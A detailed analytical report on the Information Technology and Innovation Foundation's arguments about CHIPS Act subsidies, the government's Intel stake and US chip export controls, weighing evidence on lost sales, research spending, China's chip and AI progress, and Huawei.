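# The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation on chip export controls, the CHIPS Act and the AI Diffusion Rule

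## ITIF, Stephen Ezell and their support for the CHIPS Act

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that promotes policies on technology, trade and industry. It wants the US government to pay companies to build chip factories at home. It also opposes most US export controls on chips, which are rules against sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. ITIF argues that these controls contradict the subsidies because they reduce chipmakers' revenue, while the subsidies are meant to strengthen those companies. Congress created the subsidies in the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, two months before the first broad controls on chip sales to China.

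### The think tank and its funders

Robert D. Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 and is still its president. The organisation is a nonpartisan nonprofit that professes a "considered faith in markets and businesses of all sizes" and supports "limited, but smart state action". Its code of ethics includes "editorial independence". ITIF says Congress took the 2022 CHIPS Act's programme of regional innovation hubs from one ITIF proposal and its foundation for energy security from another.

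ITIF's *Our Supporters*, a list of donors who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, includes the chip companies Intel, Samsung, Texas Instruments, TSMC, Infineon, Nvidia and Qualcomm, along with the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade body. Chipmakers gain from the CHIPS Act's subsidies if they build factories in the United States, and from looser export controls if they sell chips worldwide. The list also includes Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, all large users of chips. ITIF does not publish how much each donor gave, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its budget comes from chipmakers.

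Stephen Ezell signed ITIF's main submissions on chip subsidies. He was vice president for global innovation policy in 2022 and is now executive vice president, according to his ITIF staff profile. Before ITIF, he worked at Nasdaq and cofounded a consulting firm that studied innovation in services. He wrote *Innovation Economics* (2012) with Atkinson. Much of his recent work concerns medicines.

ITIF's staff divide the subject among themselves. Ezell writes about subsidies, the Chinese company Huawei and China's chip industry, on which he published long reports in 2021 and 2024. Atkinson responded to the October 2023 export controls, which tightened the 2022 controls. Daniel Castro addressed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips. Trelysa Long and Rodrigo Balbontin wrote the 2025 studies of the controls' effects.

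### How chips are made, and why volume matters

Ezell (2022) divided the industry into three stages in comments to the Commerce Department that March. The first is design, in which engineers work out the circuits. A new design can take as many as 2,000 people up to two years. The second is fabrication, in which a factory, or fab, builds up the circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer. In the third stage, workers and machines cut up the wafer, test the chips and package them. Nvidia only designs chips, TSMC makes chips that other companies design, and Intel does both. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer processes. ITIF calls chips below 14 nm leading-edge and those at 28 nm or above legacy.

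The first two stages require heavy spending before any sale. A leading-edge fab can cost $28 billion to build, according to ITIF's *U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Need To Be Extended and Broadened* (2025). Designing a complex 5 nm chip cost over $540 million, 18 times as much as a 65 nm design, and a 2 nm design costs over $725 million. These costs are fixed, however few chips a company sells. A $725 million design adds $725 to the cost of each chip if the company sells one million, and $72.50 if it sells ten million. A chipmaker that loses a large market must therefore recover the same costs from fewer customers, which leaves less money for the next design.

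### The cost gap

The case for subsidies starts from the fall in the American share of world chip manufacturing, from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2021. Ezell rounded this drop to 70 percent (it is 68). He warned that without new policy the share would reach 10 percent by 2030, but ITIF later put it at 10 percent already in 2022. A falling share means that other countries added capacity faster, not that American output shrank. The greater worry was the most advanced logic chips, those below 10 nm. Taiwan made 92 percent of them in 2019 and South Korea made the rest.

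Ezell attributed the decline to other governments subsidizing fabs while Washington largely did not. He wrote that building a fab and operating it for ten years costs 25 to 50 percent more in the United States than abroad, and that government incentives account for 40 to 70 percent of the difference. He cited reports by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association for these figures and for the fall from 37 to 12 percent. Because the association represents the industry that receives the subsidies, and also funds ITIF, there is reason to treat the figures as estimates from an interested party, although they may still be correct.

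The table below shows the calculations. Its last two rows add the illustrative assumption that half of the American fab's ten-year cost is for buildings and equipment that qualify for a tax credit.

| Ten-year cost, with a foreign fab at 100 | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| American fab | 125 | 150 |
| Gap | 25 | 50 |
| Part due to foreign incentives | 10 to 17.5 | 20 to 35 |
| Part due to labour, land, regulation and other costs | 7.5 to 15 | 15 to 30 |
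| Value of a 25 percent credit | 15.6 | 18.8 |
| Value of a 35 percent credit | 21.9 | 26.3 |

Even if every foreign government stopped subsidizing fabs, an American fab would still cost 7.5 to 30 percentage points more, so subsidies that only match foreign ones leave it at a disadvantage. A tax credit alone may nearly close the smallest gap, but even at 35 percent it covers only about half of the largest. Ezell conceded in his November 2022 comments for ITIF, *Implementation of the CHIPS Incentives Program*, that even with generous subsidies, many new American plants would probably cost more to run than some plants overseas.

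ITIF has been inconsistent about how much more it costs to build a fab in the United States. In June 2025 it wrote that an American fab costs at least 30 percent more than one in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore, and 37 to 50 percent more than one in China. Two months later, in *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025), it wrote that building in Asia was "about 30 percent less expensive" and building in China about 50 percent cheaper. The later figures imply a much larger difference, because if a Chinese fab costs half as much as an American one, the American one costs 100 percent more.

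### What Congress passed and what ITIF asked for

Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for chips, including $39 billion in manufacturing incentives and $13.2 billion for research and development. Separately, it created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip factories and in plants that make chipmaking equipment. Hodge (2022), in *Chips Are Down in Semiconductor Tax World*, put the cost of the credit at $24 billion.

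Ezell had pressed for most of this in March 2022. He supported $10.5 billion for commercially oriented research over five years, arguing that federal spending specific to chips was only $1.7 billion in 2019, compared with about $40 billion from companies. He backed a national research consortium modeled on SEMATECH, the partnership that industry and government set up in 1987, and a new institute for chip packaging, work that had moved almost entirely to Southeast Asia. He also wanted faster environmental permits, easier green cards for science graduates and a tax credit that covered chip design. In a July statement, he called on Congress to send the bill to the president within a week.

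Some critics wanted loans, or warrants that would let the government buy shares at a set price. Ezell's firmest view was that such a package would be "next to worthless", because chip companies could already raise capital. The cost of operating in the United States kept them away, and a loan does almost nothing to lower that cost because the company must repay it.

In November Ezell advised the department to choose among applicants through something close to a reverse auction, favouring the companies that offered the largest investment for the smallest grant. He wanted most of the money to go to the largest fabs, on the theory that suppliers follow them, and thought loans made sense only for smaller suppliers with weak finances. He rejected tests based on inclusive growth, high returns or share buybacks, in which a company buys its own stock. He argued that the United States had become a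 "price taker" in the contest for factories, and that each added condition would send some investment elsewhere. He said the programme should be judged by whether companies built factories, and then by what happened to output, market share and trade after three, five and ten years.

ITIF gave more detailed advice in February 2023 in *How the Commerce Department Can Implement CHIPS for Maximum Impact*. It asked officials to count each fab on a large site as a separate investment, so that a company would not lose support by building several together. Intel had announced two fabs in Ohio and might build eight; TSMC had announced two in Arizona and might build six. ITIF also wanted the department to pay 40 percent of each grant up front and 30 percent in each of the next two years, and not to reduce grants to account for the tax credit that companies would also claim.

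By the end of the Biden administration, the department had awarded well over 90 percent of the grants but paid out only $4.3 billion, about 11 percent of the $39 billion. ITIF blamed part of the delay on conditions such as plans for workers' child care and investment in affordable housing. Its main answer to the charge that politics distorts subsidies is to remove every goal except closing the cost gap. But under ITIF's proposed payment schedule, the government would have paid billions before factories were finished, protected only by its power to claw the money back.

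The dispute over buybacks is about whether a subsidy changes what a company does. The law bars companies from spending CHIPS money on buybacks, but the Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* points out that a grant for a factory can free other cash for shareholders. ITIF replies that without the grant the factory would not exist in the United States, or would be too small, and that higher American costs will use up the whole grant. That reply holds only for projects that the grant brings to the country, and officials cannot easily tell which ones companies would have built there anyway. Ezell's auction would have helped, because an applicant that needs little money can win by requesting a small grant.

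### The tax credit and the results so far

ITIF came to regard the tax credit as more important than the grants. Companies had to negotiate for a grant without knowing how large it would be or when it would arrive, but ITIF argued that they could count on the credit as soon as they broke ground. Because the credit is automatic, it also leaves officials less room for favouritism. However, tax confidentiality hides how much the government spends, and on whom, from the public and most of Congress, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Implementing Industrial Policy*.

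ITIF has asked Congress to extend the credit to the end of the decade and broaden it to cover companies that design chips. For design, it backed the STAR Act, a bill for a 25 percent credit on design research. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *STAR Act HR 802 one pager* (2025) made the same two requests. ITIF also asked for a further 25 percent "Super CHIPS" credit for machinery, equipment and buildings across advanced industries, which it attributes to a 2024 tax paper by Atkinson.

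Congress instead raised the credit from 25 to 35 percent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, for property that companies put into service after the end of that year. ITIF wrote that the law also "extended" the credit to construction that begins by the end of 2026, but that was already the deadline. As Leddy explains in *Bipartisan push for semiconductor credit extension, expansion*, Congress did not change the expiry date of 31 December 2026. A company that starts construction in January 2027 will not get the credit unless Congress acts. The law also did not make chip design eligible.

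On 19 November 2026 Senators John Cornyn (Republican, Texas) and Mark Kelly (Democrat, Arizona) introduced a five-year extension, which went to the Senate Finance Committee. The committee's leaders from both parties had already called for an extension in August. Hodge had warned in 2022 that chips would join wool, mohair and ethanol among the industries that taxpayers support "forever". The campaign for renewal supports at least part of that prediction. Ezell in effect accepts the prediction, writing that competition in subsidies is "here to stay" unless governments, including China's, sign a binding agreement to limit them.

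Announced investment is still growing. ITIF counted $540 billion and more than 100 projects in June 2025. Industry groups counted over $640 billion and 140 projects in the May *AMIC Multiassociation Letter* (2026). The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* that the total had passed $825 billion by late November, with more than 160 projects in 30 states. These totals cover announced plans rather than money spent, and they don't separate the factories that the subsidies caused from those that demand for AI chips would have brought anyway.

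The industry letter credits the investment with "more than tripling" American capacity, but the Semiconductor Industry Association presents the tripling as a projection for 2022 to 2032. Tripling capacity would also not restore the share of world capacity that the United States held in 1990. Its share would rise from 10 percent to only 25 percent, even if no other country built anything for a decade. ITIF makes a stronger claim about the newest chips, citing a forecast that the American share of advanced logic capacity will go from almost nothing in 2022 to 28 percent by 2032. By that measure, reshoring could considerably reduce dependence on Taiwan while most of the world's chipmaking stays abroad. Packaging, suppliers and skilled workers also remain limits, as Ezell noted in 2022.

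The AI boom has given opponents a new objection. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, calls the credit a data centre subsidy and urges Congress to let it lapse. OpenAI has asked the government to extend the credit to AI infrastructure, and *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism*, a Bloomberg Government commentary, condemns the request. Booming demand does make it harder to argue that chipmakers need public money to build. But Ezell's case never depended on that argument, because he assumed in 2022 that companies would expand to meet demand and held that subsidies determine only where they do so. His position has remained consistent. In October 2026, when memory chip prices had risen more than threefold in the year, he urged Washington to expand American memory production for the long term and not to decide which buyers get scarce supply.

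### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration proposed to turn Intel's CHIPS grants into shares, and ITIF objected the day before the deal. Intel had received $2.2 billion of the $7.9 billion in grants it was due. ITIF argued that issuing new shares in return for the money would lower the value of existing stock and make it harder for Intel to raise capital later. The Biden administration had used the Act for social policy, and the Trump administration was now using it for "fiscal policy", to earn taxpayers a return.

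The objection follows from what Ezell wrote about warrants three years earlier. A grant lowers the cost of an American factory, but a sale of shares at a fair price does not, because the company gives up something worth as much as the cash it receives. The administration went ahead on 22 August, taking a stake of about 10 percent in Intel for $8.9 billion. Tierney (2025) writes in *Intel and the New State Capitalism* that the administration agreed to vote its shares as Intel's management directs, and that the deal turned conditional grants into permanent capital "with no strings attached", which would mean the public gained shares but lost its means of making Intel build.

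The Daily Signal reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, defended the arrangement by saying that a non-voting stake rules out government intrusion. Experts whom Ruwitch (2025) interviewed doubted that such a large shareholder could avoid influencing decisions, and warned of favouritism. AEI's *Where Are the CHIPS Going to Fall?* (2025) takes a view close to ITIF's. It argues that grants and tax incentives had a coherent rationale because they left market competition in place, and that the equity stake abandons that rationale.

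CSIS's *Securing the U.S. Industrial Base in Semiconductors*, from another Washington think tank, takes the opposite view and recommends equity as one way to meet Intel's near-term financing needs, along with larger tax credits, loan guarantees and long-term orders from chip designers. The disagreement is partly about Intel's finances. Ezell's generalization that chip companies are not short of capital may have been accurate in 2022, but if Intel needed cash by 2025, equity solved a real problem, though a different one from the cost gap.

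Senator Mark Warner, a co-author of the CHIPS Act, took no firm side on the Intel stake. In *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner on Intel Corp* (Warner, 2025), he warned instead that unrestricted sales of the most advanced chips to China would "erode the value" of whatever the United States invests in its own industry. ITIF believes that export restrictions erode that value.

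## The argument that export controls weaken American chipmakers

The US introduced its first broad limits on chip sales to China on 7 October 2022. Until then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, had relied mainly on its Entity List. Companies need a licence to sell controlled items to the foreign organisations on this list. BIS had added Huawei in May 2019 and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, in December 2020. Several of the 2022 rules instead applied to China as a whole.

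### What the 2022 and 2023 rules restricted

According to CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, BIS wanted to cut China off from AI and supercomputing chips, American software for designing advanced chips, the machines that make such chips, and the American parts that Chinese companies need to build those machines themselves. The equipment limits applied to factories making logic chips at 14 or 16 nm and below, or the more advanced kinds of memory. Officials would refuse licences by default. American engineers could no longer help Chinese fabs make advanced chips, even with uncontrolled tools.

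BIS also applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make with US technology, software or equipment. Nearly all advanced chipmakers use at least one of these, so foreign companies could not simply sell China the AI chips that American companies could no longer supply.

The 2022 limit on AI chips covered only those that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia designed versions with slower links for Chinese customers. On 17 October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test. It also required licences for sales to more countries, through which Chinese companies might have obtained the chips. Most ordinary chips for phones, cars and appliances remained legal to sell to most Chinese customers.

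ITIF reacted more strongly to the 2022 export controls than the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) did. On the day of the announcement, SIA said it understood the goal of national security and asked the government to apply the rules in a targeted way, together with other countries.

### From lost sales to lost research

ITIF argues that export controls take away some of American chipmakers' sales to China, which make up a large part of their total sales. Because chipmakers pay for research out of revenue, ITIF says, they then do less of it and so lose their technical lead, while rivals collect the lost revenue and spend it on their own research.

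Ezell made most of these points in January 2023, after reports that the Biden administration had stopped approving licences for sales to Huawei. In a statement for ITIF, he wrote that China had accounted for 36 percent of American chip sales as recently as 2019. He argued that each dollar an American company earns there "is one that Chinese competitors don't earn", so a ban would help Huawei's Chinese suppliers and leave American suppliers with less to invest.

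Atkinson explained the economics that July in ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* (2023), using a hypothetical company that spends $400,000 before production begins and $10,000 to make each unit. The post gives the selling price as $14,450, but its results fit a price of $14,500. At that price, each sale contributes $4,500 towards the fixed costs, so the company breaks even at 89 units. It makes a profit of $50,000 if it sells 100 units, but loses $62,500 if controls limit it to 75. If it must also put 20 percent of its revenue into new research, each sale contributes only $1,600 and the company needs 250 sales to break even.

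The harm in this example is severe because the company starts close to break-even. If it sold 1,000 units and then lost a quarter of those sales, its profit would fall by 27 percent, from $4.1 million to just under $3 million, and its average cost per unit would rise by about 1 percent. A chipmaker with a large and profitable business outside China would earn less, but it could still afford its next design.

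*Stronger Semiconductor Export Controls on China Will Likely Harm Allied Semiconductor Competitiveness*, published on 12 October 2023, is ITIF's fullest statement of the case. It argued that companies lose feedback from Chinese customers as well as sales, and that China would retaliate, as it already had by banning some uses of Micron's memory chips and restricting exports of gallium and germanium. It invited readers to tell Intel, Micron, Nvidia or Qualcomm that their sales would shrink by a third. It warned that lost sales could lead to a "death spiral", in which lower revenue leads to less research, worse chips and lower revenue again. Atkinson repeated some of the paper's wording five days later in ITIF's statement on the new rules.

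American chipmakers stood to lose roughly a third of their sales if they sold nothing to China, but the rules left most sales to China legal. CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, which also raises the death spiral as a worst case, reports that China made 31.4 percent of the world's chip purchases in 2022 and that American companies supplied 53.4 percent of the Chinese market.

ITIF sees a contradiction between the CHIPS Act and the export controls, which it compared in the October post to subsidizing tobacco farmers while taxing cigarettes. However, the two policies partly affect different companies. The Act's manufacturing grants go to companies that build factories, while the limits on AI chips mainly cost designers such as Nvidia. The goals of having more factories at home and fewer advanced chips in China are also compatible, provided the controls do not cost the industry more than it receives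 in subsidies. That depends on how much revenue the controls remove, which ITIF has tried to estimate twice.

### ITIF's estimates

In 2019 Ezell and Caleb Foote estimated for ITIF that overly broad controls on emerging technologies would cost American companies between $14.1 billion and $56.3 billion in exports over five years and threaten 18,000 to 74,000 jobs. The estimate covered fields from biotechnology to robotics, so it is of little use for judging the effect on chips in particular. Ezell and Foote also assumed that exports would drop by 5, 10 or 20 percent instead of calculating how far controls would reduce them, so their highest figure is four times their lowest.

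Trelysa Long, with advice from Ezell, Atkinson and Balbontin, built a model for chips alone in ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (November 2025). The model estimates the cost of complete decoupling, meaning the end of all American chip sales to China, whichever government causes it.

Long started from world chip sales of $630.5 billion in 2024. China bought 24 percent of these, or $151.3 billion, and American companies supplied 50.7 percent of what China bought. If they lost all these sales, their revenue would fall by $76.7 billion a year, or about 24 percent. American companies spent 17.7 percent of their revenue on research and development. Long applied that share to the lost sales and calculated that this spending would fall by about $14 billion, from $56 billion to about $43 billion.

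To estimate job losses, Long divided the lost revenue by the industry's revenue per employee, which is roughly $920,000 for each of its 345,000 employees, and got about 83,000 jobs. SIA estimates that each chip job supports 5.7 others in the American economy, including restaurant jobs supported by engineers' spending. Applying that multiplier adds about 475,000 lost jobs.

Long repeated the calculation for partial losses, using a 10 percent loss to represent Entity List bans on particular Chinese companies. The figures below use the same method.

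| Chinese revenue lost | Lost revenue per year | Lost research per year | Lost industry jobs | Lost downstream jobs | Gain to mainland Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | 83,000 | 475,000 | $9.1 billion |
| 50 percent | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | 42,000 | 237,000 | $4.5 billion |
| 25 percent | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | 21,000 | 119,000 | $2.3 billion |
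| 10 percent | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | 8,300 | 47,000 | $0.9 billion |

Complete decoupling would cancel out the CHIPS Act's $13.2 billion for research and development within a year. In the 10 percent case, that would take almost ten years.

### Problems with the model

No US rule has come close to complete decoupling, and Long calls it hypothetical. Long models it because of a prediction that Washington will restrict the most important chips first and gradually extend the controls to all chips. The 2023 rules tightened the limits on AI chips and equipment but left most other chips alone. The 10 percent case is closer to actual policy, although the percentage is also an assumption. AI chips have become so valuable since 2022 that a ban on them alone could cost more.

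The model also omits the most important step in ITIF's argument, that less research leads to worse chips and fewer customers. Long projected that five years after complete decoupling, American companies would have 37.8 percent of world sales, compared with 48 percent without it. After ten years they would have 39.5 percent. A death spiral would push the share down over time, but here it recovers slightly because Long assumed that the lost Chinese sales would have grown more slowly than the world market.

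Long's figures fit poorly with Ezell's claim about Chinese competitors. Mainland Chinese companies would gain only $9.1 billion, or 12 percent, of the $76.7 billion lost. Companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62 billion, although ITIF had warned in 2023 that controls would hurt allied chipmakers too.

The 12-cent figure may be too low because Long divided the lost sales according to each country's share of the world market in 2022, and Chinese chipmakers are probably stronger at home than abroad. If they made all of their $28.4 billion in sales inside China, they would hold 38 percent of the part of the Chinese market that American companies do not supply. That share of the lost sales would be about $29 billion. Even then, more than 60 cents of each dollar of lost sales would go to companies outside mainland China.

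These gains also depend on Long's assumption that Washington would not use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which BIS had already applied to advanced chips in 2022. Where the rule applies, most foreign suppliers cannot legally replace American ones, so Chinese buyers must use Chinese chips or go without. Foreign rivals would then earn less, and Chinese companies might earn more.

An older case suggests that foreign suppliers may not fully replace American ones even without such a rule. In 2007 BIS restricted 59 categories of goods with possible military uses, after removing 18 others from its draft list. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only goods from the 18 categories. Imports of the restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5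 percent, and imports from the whole world fell by 55.4 percent. Other foreign suppliers evidently did not replace all the lost American goods, though Chinese suppliers may have replaced some of the rest.

American chipmakers passed Long's five-year revenue projection in the first year. Long expected them to earn about $396 billion after five years without decoupling. According to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026), world sales reached $795.6 billion in 2025. Opportimes (2026) reported an SIA figure of 53.4 percent for American companies' share, which comes to about $425 billion.

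Sales have grown even faster since. They reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026). EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) reports that WSTS, the industry's statistics body, now expects $1.8 trillion for the year. Long's projections imply a world market of only about $1.1 trillion in ten years.

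Growth in chip sales raises the amount American companies would lose without China but lowers it as a share of their revenue. Chip sales in China rose by 17.3 percent in 2025, according to SIA's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* (2026). If Long's figure for Chinese demand grew at that rate and American companies kept their share of it, complete decoupling would have cost them about $90 billion that year. That would have been 21 percent of their revenue, down from 24 percent in 2024, and their remaining sales of about $335 billion would still have exceeded their 2024 total of $318 billion.

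By September 2026, chip sales were 124.9 percent higher than a year earlier in China and 191.7 percent higher in the Americas, according to 凤凰网's *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (2026). Export controls still have a cost, because even a growing company would have more to spend on research if it had kept its Chinese customers. But this growth makes it harder to argue that American chipmakers need those customers to survive.

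### What happened to the companies

The strongest evidence that controls reduce revenue comes from *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The paper matched Chinese organisations that BIS had added to the Entity List and two similar lists with their American suppliers, then tracked the share prices of 156 suppliers through 250 such events between 2010 and 2022. Over the 20 days after an announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 percent relative to what wider market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost about $130 billion.

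Crosignani and colleagues also compared the accounts of affected suppliers with those of similar-sized companies in the same industry that exported to other Chinese customers. The comparison ran from three years before a listing to three years after. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent. They dropped some Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps fearing that those customers would resell the goods to listed companies, and did not make up the loss with new customers at home or in allied countries. Non-American suppliers to the listed companies gained revenue. These results support ITIF's claims that controls cut sales and that rivals benefit. Jobs fell about three quarters as much as revenue, so Long's assumption that they fall by the same percentage is somewhat too strong.

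The study is weaker evidence about the October 2022 rules because it covers suppliers in all industries and its company accounts end in 2022. *Collateral Damage* nevertheless attributes the $130 billion loss to the announcement of 7 October 2022. According to CSIS's own figures, an index of 30 chip companies fell by 8 percent after that announcement and later recovered.

The study's design may also favour finding harm, because Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 cases in which a Chinese customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. They report similar but noisier results with those cases included. They found no significant fall in spending on buildings and equipment, and their tests of company accounts did not cover research spending.

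In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher sorted the 30 companies that made up the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index in September 2024 by what their managers had told investors about the controls. Affected companies spent 68 percent more on research in the two years after October 2022 than in the two years before, while unaffected companies spent 27 percent more. After the Huawei listing in 2019, research spending rose by about 30 percent in both groups, and patent filings rose by 21 percent at affected companies and 12 percent at the others. No managers reported in the investor calls after the 2019 listing that the controls had reduced innovation. Schumacher found "no substantial evidence to date" of harm to innovation.

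The 68 percent does not mean that controls helped. BIS restricted the chips and machines behind the AI boom, so the affected companies also had the fastest-growing customers, as Schumacher acknowledges. They might have spent more if they could have sold freely to China. The sample also favours companies that had done well, since a chipmaker crippled by the controls would probably have dropped out of the index by 2024. The Huawei comparison is more useful because the AI boom distorts it less, and it shows no gap in research spending. Together with the New York Fed results, it suggests that chipmakers can lose sales and still protect their research for at least two years. Schumacher warned against reading the findings as support for expanding controls indiscriminately.

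There is little evidence that export controls have even reduced sales for companies that make chipmaking equipment. In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen collected the revenues of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest American equipment makers. Their sales in China grew faster than their sales elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure was an estimate). Allen thinks Chinese fabs were stockpiling machines before further controls arrived, which would mean that some of these sales replaced later ones. He also argues that the controls changed who bought which machines more than they changed total demand. China bought more equipment for legacy chips, while advanced machines went to fabs in other countries.

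Allen did find a different harm, a shift of production out of the United States. In 2016 the three companies' equipment sales to China were about 1.1 times the value of American equipment exports to China. By 2024 they were 3.1 times as large, so the companies were supplying most of their Chinese customers from factories abroad. Allen attributes much of the shift to controls that at first covered only goods shipped from the United States. ITIF's model would not count any American jobs that moved with the production, because it calculates job losses from lost revenue, and these companies' revenue grew.

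## Whether controls slow China's progress in chips and AI

Lost American sales might be worth accepting if controls held China back. ITIF argues that controls do not delay China, that they push China to become self-sufficient sooner, and that any delay is not worth the sales American companies lose. It often fails to separate these claims, which need different evidence. China could become more self-sufficient because of controls and still spend years making worse chips than it could have bought.

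### Ezell's 2024 assessment of Chinese chipmaking

Ezell's fullest study of China's chip industry is ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, from August 2024. He examined several Chinese companies picked at random from a European Union ranking of corporate research spending, consulted experts in interviews and a roundtable, and compared data on scientific papers and patents. He warned that China discloses less about its industries than it once did.

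The results differed widely between parts of the industry. The table's estimate for chip design comes from ITIF's summary of the study, *China’s Semiconductor Strategy Produces Uneven Results, New Report Finds*.

| Part of the industry | China's position in 2024 | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Volume manufacture of leading-edge logic chips | About five years behind | SMIC was making 7 nm chips; TSMC and Samsung had begun mass production at 3 nm in 2022 |
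| Design of logic chips | About two years behind | Analysts put Huawei's 2023 phone 18 to 24 months behind its rivals |
| Memory chips | Several years behind | One analyst saw a ten-year lag in the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need |
| Chipmaking equipment | Further behind, perhaps by five generations | A Chinese company claimed a 28 nm lithography machine in 2023; TSMC was making 28 nm chips by 2011 |
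| Legacy chips | Competitive, mainly on price | 31 percent of world production in 2023, with a forecast of 39 percent in 2027 |
| Packaging and testing | Large, but weak in the newest methods | 38 percent of the market in 2023 |

In its summary, ITIF attributes these mixed results to the extreme complexity of chipmaking and to Western export controls that limit China's access to new tools. A month later, in a comparison of ten industries described in its *China ‘Closing Gap’ With West In AI* (2024), ITIF called China's progress striking in most fields but "somewhat frustrated by export controls on equipment" in semiconductors. So ITIF accepts that at least some controls cause delay.

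Ezell also gave examples of companies that controls had hurt. YMTC, China's leading maker of flash memory, had reached 5 percent of the world market by 2021, and Apple was considering its chips for iPhones. After BIS put YMTC on the Entity List in December 2022, the company laid off 10 percent of its staff and cut back its expansion plans. Biren, which designs AI chips, lost access to TSMC's factories in October 2023 and had to turn to SMIC. Ezell wrote that controls had "certainly slowed" Biren, though analysts still expected it to be a serious competitor.

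The Chinese chipmaker SMIC made its 7 nm chips by working around a control on the newest lithography machines, which print circuits on a wafer by shining light through a patterned mask. These machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print finer lines than the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light used in older machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Netherlands has blocked their sale to China since 2019. SMIC instead used DUV machines and exposed each wafer several times to get finer patterns. This takes longer, costs more and makes high-volume production difficult.

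One of Ezell's experts, Dan Hutcheson of the research firm TechInsights, said Chinese chipmakers were two generations behind in 2024, just as they had been five and ten years earlier. The steady gap could mean that controls made little difference, or that they stopped China from catching up despite roughly $150 billion in state support over the decade.

### ITIF's report on Chinese AI

ITIF was more dismissive of controls in its work on AI. Hodan Omaar wrote in ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024) that the controls had achieved "limited success" and had helped spur China to develop its own technology. ITIF's press release, *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024), called them "counterproductive".

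Omaar's evidence is more mixed than that word suggests. The experts she interviewed disagreed, and some thought controls were hurting Chinese AI in the short term. In one study of 20 Chinese language models, developers had built 17 with Nvidia chips and only three with Chinese ones. Chinese companies were getting around the rules by renting American chips through cloud services and buying them from resellers. Some resellers reported that prices for certain Nvidia chips had doubled within a week. These facts show that enforcement was weak, but also that Chinese developers depended on American chips and would pay much more to get them.

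Omaar's argument that China was catching up relied partly on SuperCLUE, a test of how well models handle Chinese. The best American model led the best Chinese one by six points in April 2024 and by four in June. Two rounds of a Chinese-language test are weak evidence of the overall gap, and they can't show how large it would have been without controls.

### What happened to Huawei

*Backfire* (October 2025), Rodrigo Balbontin's study of Huawei, is ITIF's most detailed case against controls. Balbontin argues that Washington's attempt to cripple the company made it more innovative and cost American suppliers at least $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024.

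To reach that figure, Balbontin started from Huawei's purchases before the controls, when about 33 percent of its operating costs went to American suppliers. BIS does not publish the licences it granted afterwards, but anecdotal evidence suggested that the share fell to between 5 and 10 percent. Balbontin assumed 15 percent to keep his estimate of lost sales conservative. He then considered four scenarios, in which Huawei's sales either followed their actual path or grew like those of Western competitors, and Huawei either kept buying from American companies at the old rate or planned to stop entirely by 2027.

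The 2027 assumption matters because sales that Huawei had already decided to end are not a cost of controls. Balbontin also presents plenty of evidence that Huawei was preparing to do without American suppliers. A US House committee report warned in 2012 about the company's links to the Chinese military. Huawei began work on its own operating system as early as 2013 or 2014, and its chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, described its products as a "spare tire" in case the United States cut off supplies. Huawei more than tripled its inflation-adjusted research spending between 2013 and 2020.

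Controls forced Huawei to rely on its backup software. The company released its operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019, three months after the United States added it to the Entity List, and the system now runs on more than a billion devices. Google and Microsoft lost Huawei as a customer and now compete with it. This is good evidence that controls sped up the use of Chinese software, although Huawei had begun the work earlier.

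The company's market shares give a less favourable picture of its recovery:

| Measure | Before | Low point | Latest figure in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| World telecom equipment | 29 percent (early 2018) | Not given | 31 percent (2024) |
| World sales of equipment for mobile networks | 30 percent (2016) | Not given | At least 31 percent |
| World smartphone shipments | 20 percent (2019) | Almost zero | 4 percent (December 2024) |
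| HiSilicon's share of smartphone chips | 16 percent (mid-2020) | Zero (mid-2022) | 4 percent (early 2025) |

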